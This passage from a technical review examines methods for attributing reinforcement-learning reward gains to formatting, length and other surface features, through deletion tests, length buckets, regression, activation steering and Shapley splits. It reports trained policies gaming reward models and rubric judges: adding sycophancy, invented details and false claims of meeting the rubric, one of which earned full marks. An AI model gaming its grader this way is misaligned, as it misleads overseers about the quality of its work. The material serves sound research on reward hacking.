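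The gold reward may itself be too high for answers with invented details. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had language models add false but plausible details to answers about fictitious events. The Skywork model's score rose by 2.52 points on its own scale, while the judge preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time. This is compatible with the lower gold scores for invention in the rent study, because a reward model can score an honest answer above a made-up one and still raise an answer's score when false details are added. But it suggests that the rent figures leave out some of the reward for invention.

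Wang and colleagues also tested sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a wrong answer that the user suggests. Within each policy, the proxy scored sycophantic answers about the same as other answers, but the gold reward scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, so they have high rent. Training changed how often the policies gave sycophantic answers by only 9 percentage points at most. If an editor could remove the sycophancy from the final outputs, the study's formula would still assign it a share of excess rent.

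These probes compare different answers, so unlike a removal test, they don't hold the rest of the text fixed. They also use questions designed to provoke the behaviour, whereas few prompts in the main experiment contain false premises or involve things that don't exist. The results show that the proxies reward some kinds of bad content, but not how much of the unexplained rent comes from that content.

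### Formatting in released models

The policies in these experiments are far smaller than the models people use, so Wang and colleagues ran their detectors on three public series of models with seven or eight billion parameters, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. They generated one response to each of 1,000 prompts with every version. The share of responses with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training and then stayed flat. Their limit of 1,024 tokens cut off as many as 41% of the responses from one version of OLMo 3, but raising it to 3,400 changed the measured rises by less than one percentage point.

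The preference stage of all three series used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so there is no reward-model gain from training to divide up. The researchers report how often the formatting occurs and the outputs' gold-reward scores, but not how those scores change when the formatting is removed. Results from the released models show that preference training also increases formatting outside the small testbed, but not how much any score depends on it.

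### Changing the scorer instead of the text

Researchers can also change how the scorer treats a feature and leave the text unchanged. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) does this with benchmark accuracy instead of a reward-model score. Its models were trained on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and they also scored higher on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. On such benchmarks, a program called an answer extractor finds the final answer in the model's text. Some extractors search only inside a box, which is mathematical markup that models often learn to put around their final answer. One model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before training and put the letter B in a box after training. Both answers are right, but an extractor that searches only inside boxes counts only the second.

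Lyu scored the same outputs with answer extractors from public code and with a new one that accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside a box. Across four pairs of untrained and trained models with seven billion parameters, the average gain on three multiple-choice benchmarks was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the new one. The difference, 82% of the gain, came from where the models wrote their answers. When independent language models read the responses instead, that share was 77%.

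This calculation has the same form as the portion eliminated, because it subtracts the gain under a format-neutral scorer from the original gain. The reference level is a box around every clearly stated answer, rather than zero boxes, because the new extractor in effect treats all such answers as boxed. Deleting the boxes from both models' outputs would have been useless, since an extractor that reads only boxes would score both models zero and the whole gain would disappear.

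For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training recipe, Lyu found that almost none of the gain came from format. The untrained model already used boxes when the prompt asked for them, and the trained model seldom used them otherwise. Even for the smaller models, readers can't use the 82% figure to correct published benchmark results, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that their developers don't use them for.

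In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed the scorer for policies trained on science questions. A judge model set the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. After 600 steps, 75% of one policy's responses contained claims to be correct or to meet the rubric. One response to a request for a derivation mostly described the derivation instead of giving it, included the claim that it was "at least 7000 words long", and received full marks.

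The researchers then had the same judge regrade the responses with such claims, telling it to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The policy's mean score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, an average drop of about 0.57 per regraded response. This measures how much the claims added to the final outputs' scores, as in definition (a). Calculating their share of the gain would also require regrading the starting policy's responses.

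Changing the scorer's instructions avoids the unintended changes that come with rewriting responses, but it can affect more than the scoring of one feature. A judge that must quote its evidence may become stricter about everything. For a policy trained with a different recipe, regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. This is weak evidence that the regrading was fair, because the judge regraded only the 1.7% of this policy's responses that contained the targeted claims. The score could hardly have fallen by more than 0.02, however strict the judge had become.

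None of these studies can check its estimate against a known true value. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a reward that makes part of the true value known. It adds a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. If training raises the share of responses with self-praise from 10% to 90%, the bonus contributes exactly 0.4 points to the gain. In six of their eight set-ups, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. Deleting the feature from such a policy's outputs should lower the average bonus by 0.5 times the share of responses that had it. Any fall in the ordinary judge's score would come from that judge's reaction to the feature or from unintended changes made by the edit.

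## What can be done when the feature cannot be deleted, as with length?

The deletion rules in the rent-seeking paper barely change the length of a response, so they can't be used to measure how much of a gain comes from longer answers. This is a large gap, because in one of the paper's pairings the mean response grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training. A program can't remove the extra length the way it removes bold type, because cutting an 847-token answer to 218 tokens would also remove some of its content.

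In the kettle example, the starting policy's answer has seven words, and the plain version of the trained policy's answer has 29. To cut the second answer to seven words, an editor would have to drop the proportions, the hour's wait or the second rinse. Shortening the answer removes content, as deleting a disclaimer does, so no text corresponds to r(c₁, m₀).

Lengthening the starting policy's answer is no easier. An editor could repeat "Boil some vinegar in it and rinse" in other words, or add the proportions and the waiting time. Both edits make the answer longer, but the second also improves the instructions, so a reward model may score the two versions very differently.

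Researchers have therefore tried methods that don't edit the text. Some compare responses that already differ in length, which brings back the confounding that editing avoids. Others change the reward model's internal state while it processes the text.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks: long-form questions with human preference labels (WebGPT), technical questions with labels based on upvotes (Stack), and dialogue with preference pairs that a language model generated (RLCD). They sorted the answers of the starting and trained policies into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the mean scores within each bucket. A weighted average of these differences is the non-length reward gain:

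non-length reward gain = Σ_b w_b × (R₁,b − R₀,b)

Here R₁,b and R₀,b are the mean scores of the trained and starting policies in bucket b, and w_b is the bucket's share of all answers from both policies.

An invented example with two buckets and 100 answers per policy shows the calculation:

| Bucket | Starting policy: answers | Mean score | Trained policy: answers | Mean score | Difference in mean score |
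|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Long | 20 | 2.0 | 80 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| All | 100 | 1.20 | 100 | 2.12 | 0.92 |

Each bucket holds half of the 200 answers, so the non-length reward gain is 0.5 × 0.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 22% of the total gain. The other 78% comes from the trained policy writing more long answers, which score higher.

The non-length gain depends on the weights. It would be 0.08 (9%) with the starting policy's mix of lengths (80 short, 20 long) and 0.32 (35%) with the trained policy's mix. If the answers in the two buckets differed only in length, length's part of the gain would be the total indirect effect under the first weighting and the pure indirect effect under the second. The pooled weights give a figure between these two that matches neither definition.

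These are the published results. The gains are rounded, so they reproduce the shares only approximately.

| Task | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths of the two policies' answers hardly overlap. A bucket with answers from only one policy has no difference to average, so the 2% for WebGPT is based on the starting policy's unusually long answers and the trained policy's unusually short ones. To get more overlap, Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The non-length share was then 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD. WebGPT's share rose mainly because the total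 gain fell to 0.20 points, while the non-length gain only went from 0.02 to 0.03.

More overlap wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that longer answers usually contain more content. If the kettle answers were in this dataset, the trained policy's answer would fall in a higher bucket than the starting policy's, and the method would attribute the gain from its better instructions to length. The non-length gain is only the improvement that training achieved without using more words, so a share of 2% doesn't mean that the other 98% was a reward for empty words. The buckets also mix prompts. The starting policy's long answers probably come from questions that call for a long answer, while the trained policy writes long answers to nearly everything.

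Another experiment by Singhal and colleagues shows how hard it is to change length alone. They trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. They then had a set of language-model judges compare the results with the starting policy's answers:

| Policy or method | WebGPT win rate | Stack win rate | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
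| Trained for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training for length must have changed something besides length, although the first two rows suggest that length explains nearly all of the improvement. On WebGPT, the judges preferred the length-trained policy's answers, which averaged 118 tokens, to the longest-of-eight answers, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy learned to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

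The figures are now mostly of historical interest. The WebGPT reward model scored the preferred answer higher only 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Newer reward models don't necessarily share this bias. The gold reward in Wang and colleagues' rent-seeking paper scored the shorter response higher in 55.6% of their preference pairs.

### Predicting the result at equal length

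Regression uses all the answers at once instead of sorting them into buckets. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge model gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better than a fixed baseline model's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as an unwanted mediator and uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long.

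They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(the model's answer wins) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d / s) + I)

M is the model's overall advantage over the baseline. The middle term is the effect of length. In it, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is a coefficient fitted for each model. Because tanh levels off, the tenth extra paragraph has less effect than the first. I reflects how hard the instruction is for the baseline and how much that matters for the model under evaluation. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities.

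Suppose that M and I add up to −0.4 on some instruction, that φ is 1, and that the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

Dubois and colleagues say that methods for estimating a controlled direct effect inspired their approach, which holds length at the baseline's value. They estimate the result from a fitted curve, whereas a removal test scores an actual text at the chosen level of the feature.

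The correction was tested by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. For an older version of GPT-4, the corrected win rate still rose from 21.6% when concise to 33.8% when detailed. The remaining difference could be leftover length bias, but the detailed answers may also be better, because asking for detail can change an answer's quality as well as its length.

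The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). This is moderate evidence that the corrected ranking is more useful. It doesn't confirm the estimated effect of length for any particular model, and the voters may also favour longer answers.

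The regression has the usual weakness of mediation analysis without editing. If a model writes its longest answers on the subjects it handles best, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of its greater skill on those subjects. Dubois and colleagues noticed that a developer could exploit this by truncating the model's bad answers. The regression would then attribute their poor quality to their length, and the correction would raise the model's win rate. They added a weak penalty on φ so that the regression would attribute poor performance to the model term first. This protects against deliberate cheating, but the same pattern can arise without truncation when a model gives short, poor answers on difficult subjects.

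The data may also contain no comparisons at equal length. If a trained policy writes more than the baseline on every instruction, overlap fails, and the corrected win rate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Style control

Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's, has an optional style control that works similarly. It adds length and counts of Markdown elements, such as headers and lists, to a Bradley–Terry model of the judge's choices.

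Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used both corrections on policies that they had trained from the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model. One policy learned from chat prompts and a reward model, and another from mathematics problems and a program that checked the final answer. The chat policy wrote longer answers and won more often:

| Measure | Chat policy | Mathematics policy | Difference |
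|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard win rate | 79.4% | 64.2% | 15.2 points |
| With style control | 77.0% | 62.8% | 14.2 points |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 68.8% | 30.8% | 38.0 points |
| With length control | 61.2% | 29.9% | 31.3 points |

Style control removes 1.0 of the 15.2 points, or 7% of the difference, and length control removes 6.7 of the 38.0 points, or 18%. Answer length may explain why these shares differ, since the chat policy's median answer was about a third longer than the mathematics policy's on Arena-Hard but about two thirds longer on AlpacaEval.

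Yin and colleagues conclude that length and formatting don't account for the chat policy's advantage, and both corrections support that conclusion. The exact size of a correction is less certain. Between the tenth and fifteenth pass through the training prompts, the chat policy's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rose from 58.4% to 68.8%, while its length-controlled rate rose from 45.1% to 61.2%. The length correction therefore shrank from 13.3 points to 7.6. Changes in length may partly explain this, but each version of the policy also gets its own length coefficient, which can change for other reasons.

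These percentages compare two trained policies by their win rates. They aren't shares of a reward gain, although a researcher could fit the same kind of regression to reward-model scores from before and after training.

### The slope of rent on length

Wang and colleagues did something close to this in the rent-seeking paper. Within each pairing of policy and proxy, they compared the three seeds' answers to the same prompt at the same training step. They subtracted the three-seed average from each answer's rent and log length, then estimated how the remaining differences in rent varied with those in log length. This removes the differences between questions that the bucket method leaves in.

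They then projected the slope onto the whole of training:

share of excess rent = (slope of rent on log length × rise in mean log length) / excess rent

| Policy | Proxy | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Slope of proxy reward | Slope of gold reward | Share of excess rent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 224 → 420 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 22% (15–29%) |
| Qwen | Llama | 218 → 847 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 30% (22–39%) |
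| Llama | Qwen | 224 → 308 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 14% (11–17%) |
| Llama | Llama | 218 → 553 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 22% (18–26%) |

Longer answers received more proxy reward in every pairing. The gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies and fell for the Llama policies. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the Qwen policies elaborate while the Llama policies pad. If they are right, the effect of length depends on what the extra words contain.

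The effect also changed during training. On the starting policies' responses, proxy and gold reward changed with length at almost the same rate, so length earned almost no excess proxy reward. A correction estimated from those responses would have missed the 14% to 30% effect that appeared later.

For the first pairing, the rise in length can be calculated from the published numbers. Excess rent was about 0.8 standard deviations, so length's 22% share is about 0.18. The slope of rent on log length is 0.17 − 0.06 = 0.11, so mean log length must have risen by about 1.6, equivalent to a fivefold increase in length. Yet mean length less than doubled. Both can be true if many of the starting policy's answers were only a few words long and grew into full paragraphs. In that case, the calculation applies a slope from presumably much smaller differences between seeds to a very large change in length.

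For the proxy reward itself, the same arithmetic gives a rough figure of 0.27 (a slope of 0.17 times 1.6), or 14% of the gain of 2.0. This is far below the 98% that the bucket method attributes to length on WebGPT. Better reward models probably explain much of the difference, but the bucket method's figure also includes differences between prompts.

Wang and colleagues describe their estimate as correlational and say that it overlaps with formatting. A policy that writes longer answers than its siblings may also use more headers or invent more details, and the slope includes the reward gained from both. They tested the method on synthetic data with a true slope of 0.5 and recovered 0.51, which confirms that the calculation works but not that length caused the gain in reward.

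### Holding a signal fixed inside the reward model

A reward model computes many internal numbers, called activations, from a text before it produces a score. If some of these activations carry information about length, a researcher could fix them at one value without changing the text. Shinoda and colleagues set style-related neurons to their medians in this way to estimate a controlled direct effect.

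For each stylistic property, they chose the neurons whose activity at the end of the text correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. This gave about 21,500 neurons (1.7% of the total) in a small reward model called GRM and 1,900 (0.085%) in FsfairX.

Fixing these neurons didn't stop FsfairX from favouring longer answers. When it picked the best and worst of several responses for a training dataset, the best was the longer of the two in 63.2% of pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after it. For GRM, the figure fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. FsfairX's unchanged preference doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may sometimes be better. But subtracting a length penalty from its scores raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% on benchmark pairs where the shorter answer was correct, and lowered it by less than two points where the longer one was, which suggests there was a bias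 to correct. Fixing the neurons raised accuracy on the same pairs by only 0.1 points.

Fixing a set of neurons is equivalent to fixing a visible feature only under two conditions:

- The feature affects the score only through those neurons.
- Those neurons carry no other information that affects the score.

For length in FsfairX, the first condition probably fails because information about length still reaches the score by other routes. The second condition is doubtful for any neuron chosen by correlation. If longer answers in the sample are also more thorough, a neuron that tracks thoroughness will correlate with length, and fixing it will remove a signal of quality. The result may still be a controlled direct effect with respect to the fixed neurons, but not with respect to length.

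Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, chose their internal signals more carefully. They had a language model write 500 responses in Markdown, each with a plain copy in the same words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown versions and set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

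They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, where a reward model must choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. These are the averages across the six models:

| Test pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has more formatting (Easy) | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Both have the same formatting (Normal) | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Incorrect answer has more formatting (Hard) | 46.2% | 53.5% |

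The gap between the first and last rows measures how much style affects the scores. It shrank by 30%, from 41.9 points to 29.5. The remaining gap may come from Markdown signals outside the ten features, or from other differences in style. In either case, deleting the markup from the text, unlike zeroing the features, gives the score that the answers would receive without formatting, because the reward model's input then contains no markup.

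The intervention also makes off-target changes, because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly. In the layers that Sun and colleagues used, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's version moved the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, before they zeroed any features. They compare their results with the unmodified reward model, so the published changes include this error. A placebo run that passes activations through the autoencoder without zeroing anything would show how much of the change comes from the error.

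For comparison, Sun and colleagues tried a simpler intervention without an autoencoder. They averaged the difference in activations between the Markdown and plain versions and subtracted that average while the reward model scored a response. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, where chance is 50%. They attribute this to the average difference mixing formatting with content. A controlled direct effect also requires bringing formatted and plain text to a common level, which this procedure doesn't do because it subtracts the same quantity from every response, including the plain ones.

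Features that represent formatting in one reward model may have other uses in another. When Sun and colleagues took ten such features from a Skywork reward model and zeroed them in a Tulu reward model, accuracy on the Normal pairs fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Formatting can't distinguish the answers in those pairs, so the Tulu model must have been using the features for something else.

Sun and colleagues could find formatting features because they had pairs of texts with the same words but different markup. Researchers lack pairs with the same content but very different lengths, so for length they usually have to rely on correlation.

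### Checking a statistical estimate by editing

The length of a text can sometimes be changed moderately without losing content, because many texts contain some padding. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used such an edit to check a regression result. They had two versions of a judge model, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, score the same machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 scored some proposals higher than Gemma 3 did and others lower. A regression on the proposals' properties explained 46% of the variation in this difference. Length was the strongest predictor, with longer proposals tending to score higher under Gemma 4 relative to Gemma 3.

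Zhang and Yang then had a language model write two edited versions of each of the 24 proposals with the most unusual gaps. One version shortened the proposal towards 60% of its length while keeping every technical claim and number. The other removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis but kept the length. Both judges scored the original and the two edited versions three times each.

| Edit | Median length compared with the original | Change in the size of the gap (standard deviations) | Interval |
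|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 69% | +0.02 | −0.15 to +0.21 |
| Neutral style | 98% | +0.04 | −0.06 to +0.15 |

Shortening the proposals didn't reduce the gaps, which suggests that length itself didn't produce them. Random variation in the judges' scores doesn't explain this result, since rescoring the unedited proposals closely reproduced the original gaps (a correlation of 0.93). More likely, longer proposals tend to have some other property that the two judges value differently, such as a more detailed method, and that property remains after shortening.

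With only 24 proposals, the experiment can only rule out effects larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. Smaller effects could still matter, because the average gap between the two judges across the wider pool was only 0.11. The compression fell short of its target, perhaps because the claims took up too much of the text. The regression's listed predictors included length but no measure of style, so only the compression directly tests one of the regression's findings.

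The outcome in this experiment was the difference between two judges' scores. If both judges reward length equally, shortening a proposal lowers both scores and leaves the gap unchanged. The result is therefore evidence against length as the cause of the disagreement, but it doesn't show whether either judge rewards length.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) also got different results from regression and rewriting in *SEAL*. They had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, and regressed the reward model's scores on the labels, with a separate constant for each prompt. Eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than other text with the same labels. They then had a language model reword 1% of the pairs and checked which changes made the reward model stop agreeing with the human preference. Changes in sentiment raised the odds of disagreement by 12%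 to 13%, and no other change, including in eloquence, had a significant effect. The two analyses measured different outcomes, and a score can change without reversing a preference, but the regression coefficient was still a poor guide to the effect of rewriting.

A researcher could use Zhang and Yang's compression edit to study a reward gain by shortening the trained policy's answers, keeping every claim, and scoring them again. A large drop in reward would suggest that the extra words themselves had raised the scores, while a small drop would suggest that the longer answers had scored well because of their content. The test would also need a placebo rewrite at the original length.

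## Can the shares of several features be added up?

Adding the separate shares for headers, lists and closing summaries usually gives the wrong figure for their combined share, and so for the share left to everything else. In the forecasting paper by Wang and colleagues, deleting headers and bold type removes about 9% of the proxy gain, and deleting list markers removes about 1%. Deleting all three together removes about 24%, compared with a sum of about 10%.

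### Features that stand in for each other

Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer that has headers, bullet points or both. If an answer has both, deleting only one of them doesn't change the score, because the other remains. The separate effects therefore add up to zero, but deleting both lowers the score by half a point.

A different reward model might add 0.5 points only when headers and bullet points appear together. Deleting either feature then lowers the reward by 0.5, and so does deleting both, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

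With a and b for the levels of the two features, the separate drops add up to the joint drop whenever the reward has the form

r(c, a, b) = f(c, a) + g(c, b)

The value of each feature may depend on the rest of the text, c, but not on the other feature.

In the forecasting paper, removing only headers and bold type lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing only list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing all of them together lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. Wang and colleagues treat the excess of 0.283 as an interaction and conclude that the two features are substitutes for this reward model, meaning that each adds less to the score when the other is present.

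### The order of removal

If an editor deletes the headers and bold type first, the gain falls by 0.174, and deleting the list markers next lowers it by the remaining 0.311. In the opposite order, deleting the list markers lowers the gain by 0.028, and deleting the headers and bold type lowers it by 0.457. The effect of deleting headers and bold type therefore depends on whether the list markers are still there.

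Both figures are useful. The smaller, 0.174, is what a developer would lose by banning headers and bold type but allowing lists. The larger is what headers and bold type add to an answer with no list markers.

The same calculation works for the gold reward and for rent:

| Drop in score (standard deviations) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold, removed first | 0.174 | 0.313 | −0.139 |
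| Headers and bold, removed last | 0.457 | 0.172 | 0.285 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.316 | 0.243 | 0.073 |
| List markers, removed first | 0.028 | 0.044 | −0.016 |
| List markers, removed last | 0.311 | −0.097 | 0.408 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.170 | −0.027 | 0.196 |
| Both removed | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.269 |

The order in which features are removed even changes the sign of the effect on rent. Removing headers and bold type raises rent by 0.139 if they are removed first but lowers it by 0.285 if they are removed last.

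Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how much of a disease each risk factor explains. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust gets the remaining 10.0%. The paper also describes a proposal to average each factor's contribution over all possible orders, so that the contributions add up to the joint figure.

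### Splitting the joint effect equally

This average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a player's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the players could join. For text, the players are features, and a feature's marginal contribution is the change in score when an editor deletes it from the text left at that point. Two features can be deleted in only two orders, so headers and bold type get (0.174 + 0.457) / 2 = 0.316 and list markers get (0.028 + 0.311) / 2 = 0.170. Each feature gets its separate effect plus half of the 0.283 interaction.

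The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the joint effect that satisfies three conditions:

- Two features that always make the same contribution get the same amount.
- A feature that never changes the score gets nothing.
- If one score is the sum of two others, so are the amounts each feature gets.

Because of the third condition, the averages for rent in the table equal those for the proxy reward minus those for the gold reward.

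With this convention, the parts add up and there is no need to choose an order. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) uses it in medicine because the effects of separate pathways otherwise don't add up to the total effect, whether the other pathways are held at their untreated or treated state.

But no deletion lowers the score by 0.316. *Shapley Sets* (2023) shows the problem using the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where all three variables equal 1 and a missing variable counts as 0. Each variable gets a Shapley value of 1, yet setting X₁ to zero lowers the result by 1, while setting X₂ to zero lowers it by 2. The paper therefore treats X₂ and X₃ as a group and gives the group a single value. For formatting, that would mean reporting 0.485 for headers, bold type and list markers together.

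The split also depends on how the researcher divides the text into features. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant variable changes the values of the others, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the reward model that adds half a point for any formatting also counts bold type as formatting. If headers and bold type are one feature and lists are another, each feature gets 0.25. If all three are separate features, each gets about 0.17, so the combined share of headers and bold type rises from 0.25 to about 0.33.

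More features also require more edits. The eight rules in the rent-seeking paper can be combined in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and each combination gives a version of the response to score. This is feasible with rules, since most of them leave most responses unchanged and many versions would be identical. With a language model as the editor, it would take a lot of compute, and errors could accumulate over successive rewrites.

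### The joined lines

The joint deletion combines the two separate deletions, but it also joins the lines of each list into a paragraph. All of these calculations assume that it only combines the two deletions.

If joining the lines lowers the reward by j standard deviations once the markup is gone, the interaction is 0.283 − j, and each feature's Shapley value falls by j/2. For example, if j is 0.1, the value is 0.266 for headers and bold type and 0.120 for list markers. If j is 0.283, there is no interaction, and the separate effects of the markup add up. An equal split of the drop from joining the lines is also hard to justify, because the line breaks belong to the lists and not to the headers.

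One training result gives some support for substitution without relying on the joined lines. When Wang and colleagues raised the reward for list markers, policies used fewer headers early in training, as expected if the two are substitutes, but the drop was only 0.12 standard deviations and faded by step 200. Raising the reward for headers, however, made list markers more common, probably because the two tend to occur in the same responses.

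### Features that occur together

Effects can also fail to add up because features occur together. This is a problem for estimates that compare different answers instead of editing them. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, first with each feature on its own and then with all five in one regression:

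| Feature | Estimated alone | Estimated with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

Answers with more headers also tend to have more lists and bold type, so the estimate for headers alone includes some of the association with those features. Adding up the first column would count this overlap several times. Deleting a feature avoids the problem because it changes only that feature, but the effect can still depend on which other features are present if they interact in the scorer.

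Zilinskas and colleagues also tested for interactions and found none that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but their test couldn't have detected substitution. It multiplied the difference in one feature between the two answers by the difference in another. Swapping the answers reverses the vote but leaves this product unchanged, so the product can't represent a preference for either answer. A suitable test would multiply the two features within each answer and compare the two products.

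Adding a share measured by deletion to one measured by regression can also count the same formatting twice. For the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy in the rent-seeking paper, the eight rules account for 30% of excess rent and length accounts for 22%. These add up to about half, but they overlap, so the combined share could be well below that.

If one feature causes another, even perfect edits don't determine how to divide the gain between them. Suppose training makes answers longer, and the policy adds headers because long answers need them. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains that an effect passing through two mediators in turn can be credited to either one. Deleting the headers credits all of that effect to them, even when the policy added them only because the answer had grown.

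### Shares below zero and above 100%

In most pairings in the rent-seeking paper, deleting closing summaries raised rent, so their share of excess rent is negative. The exception is the Llama policy with the Qwen proxy, where the share is 4%. The joint share of all eight rules can also be negative. It was −29% (interval −42% to −20%) on responses that an OLMo proxy selected from a Qwen policy's samples.

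For the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, all eight rules together removed less excess rent than formatting alone (30% against 35%). Negative shares help to explain this, but formatting's own contribution may also have changed, because Wang and colleagues applied the formatting rule last, to text that had already lost its summaries and disclaimers. The published figures don't separate the two explanations, so we can't conclude that the other seven rules have a combined share of −5%. The unexplained remainder also varies with the rules applied, from 65% after formatting alone to 70% after all eight.

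A medical trial gives a similar result with much less certainty. *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction* estimates how much of a weight-loss drug's protection against heart attacks and similar events worked through various risk factors. Body weight and waist circumference together accounted for 12.3%, less than either alone. Other factors accounted for 46.0%, but adding weight and waist lowered the figure to 31.4%. The 95% interval for the 12.3% runs from −42.6% to 92.6%, so these decreases could easily be noise.

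Opposing effects can also push a share above 100%. In a worked example by Mahale, a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40 add up to 0.30, so the mediated share is 133%. A training run would give the same figure if worse content lowered the reward by 0.10 and added headers raised it by 0.40.

Mahale's rule is to calculate a share only if the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. Otherwise the researcher leaves the share undefined, flags the case and reports the number of such cases. The size limit matters because Mahale's ratio uses absolute values. With a direct effect of 0.45 and a mediated effect of −0.15, the total effect is 0.30 and the ratio would be 0.15 / 0.30, which looks like an ordinary share of 50%.

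Mahale also rejects the simpler solution of capping 133% at 100%, because that would make the step look the same as one whose entire effect actually runs through later steps. Steps whose total effect is close to zero have no defined share either, but they go into a separate count. Similarly, *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, calculates a proportion only when all the effects have the same sign.

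For text features, researchers could follow the same rule and list the opposing effects in points. A table entry such as "headers +0.40, everything else −0.10, share undefined" is more informative than 133% or 100%.

### Why small gains give unstable shares

Even when both parts have the same sign, a share is unreliable if the total gain is small. Suppose that headers add exactly 0.10 points in each of four training runs, and that the reward gain is uncertain by 0.10 points in either direction:

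| Reward gain (95% interval) | Headers' share | Share at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (1.90 to 2.10) | 5% | 4.8% to 5.3% |
| 0.30 (0.20 to 0.40) | 33% | 25% to 50% |
| 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) | 67% | 40% to 200% |
| 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15) | 200% | no finite range |

The effect of headers and the uncertainty in points are the same in every row. In the last row, the interval for the gain includes zero. The share grows without limit as the gain approaches zero from above, and it is negative when the gain is negative.

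If D is the feature's part and G is the gain, the relative error of the share is approximately

(error of D/G ÷ (D/G))² ≈ (error of D ÷ D)² + (error of G ÷ G)² − 2 × covariance of D and G ÷ (D × G)

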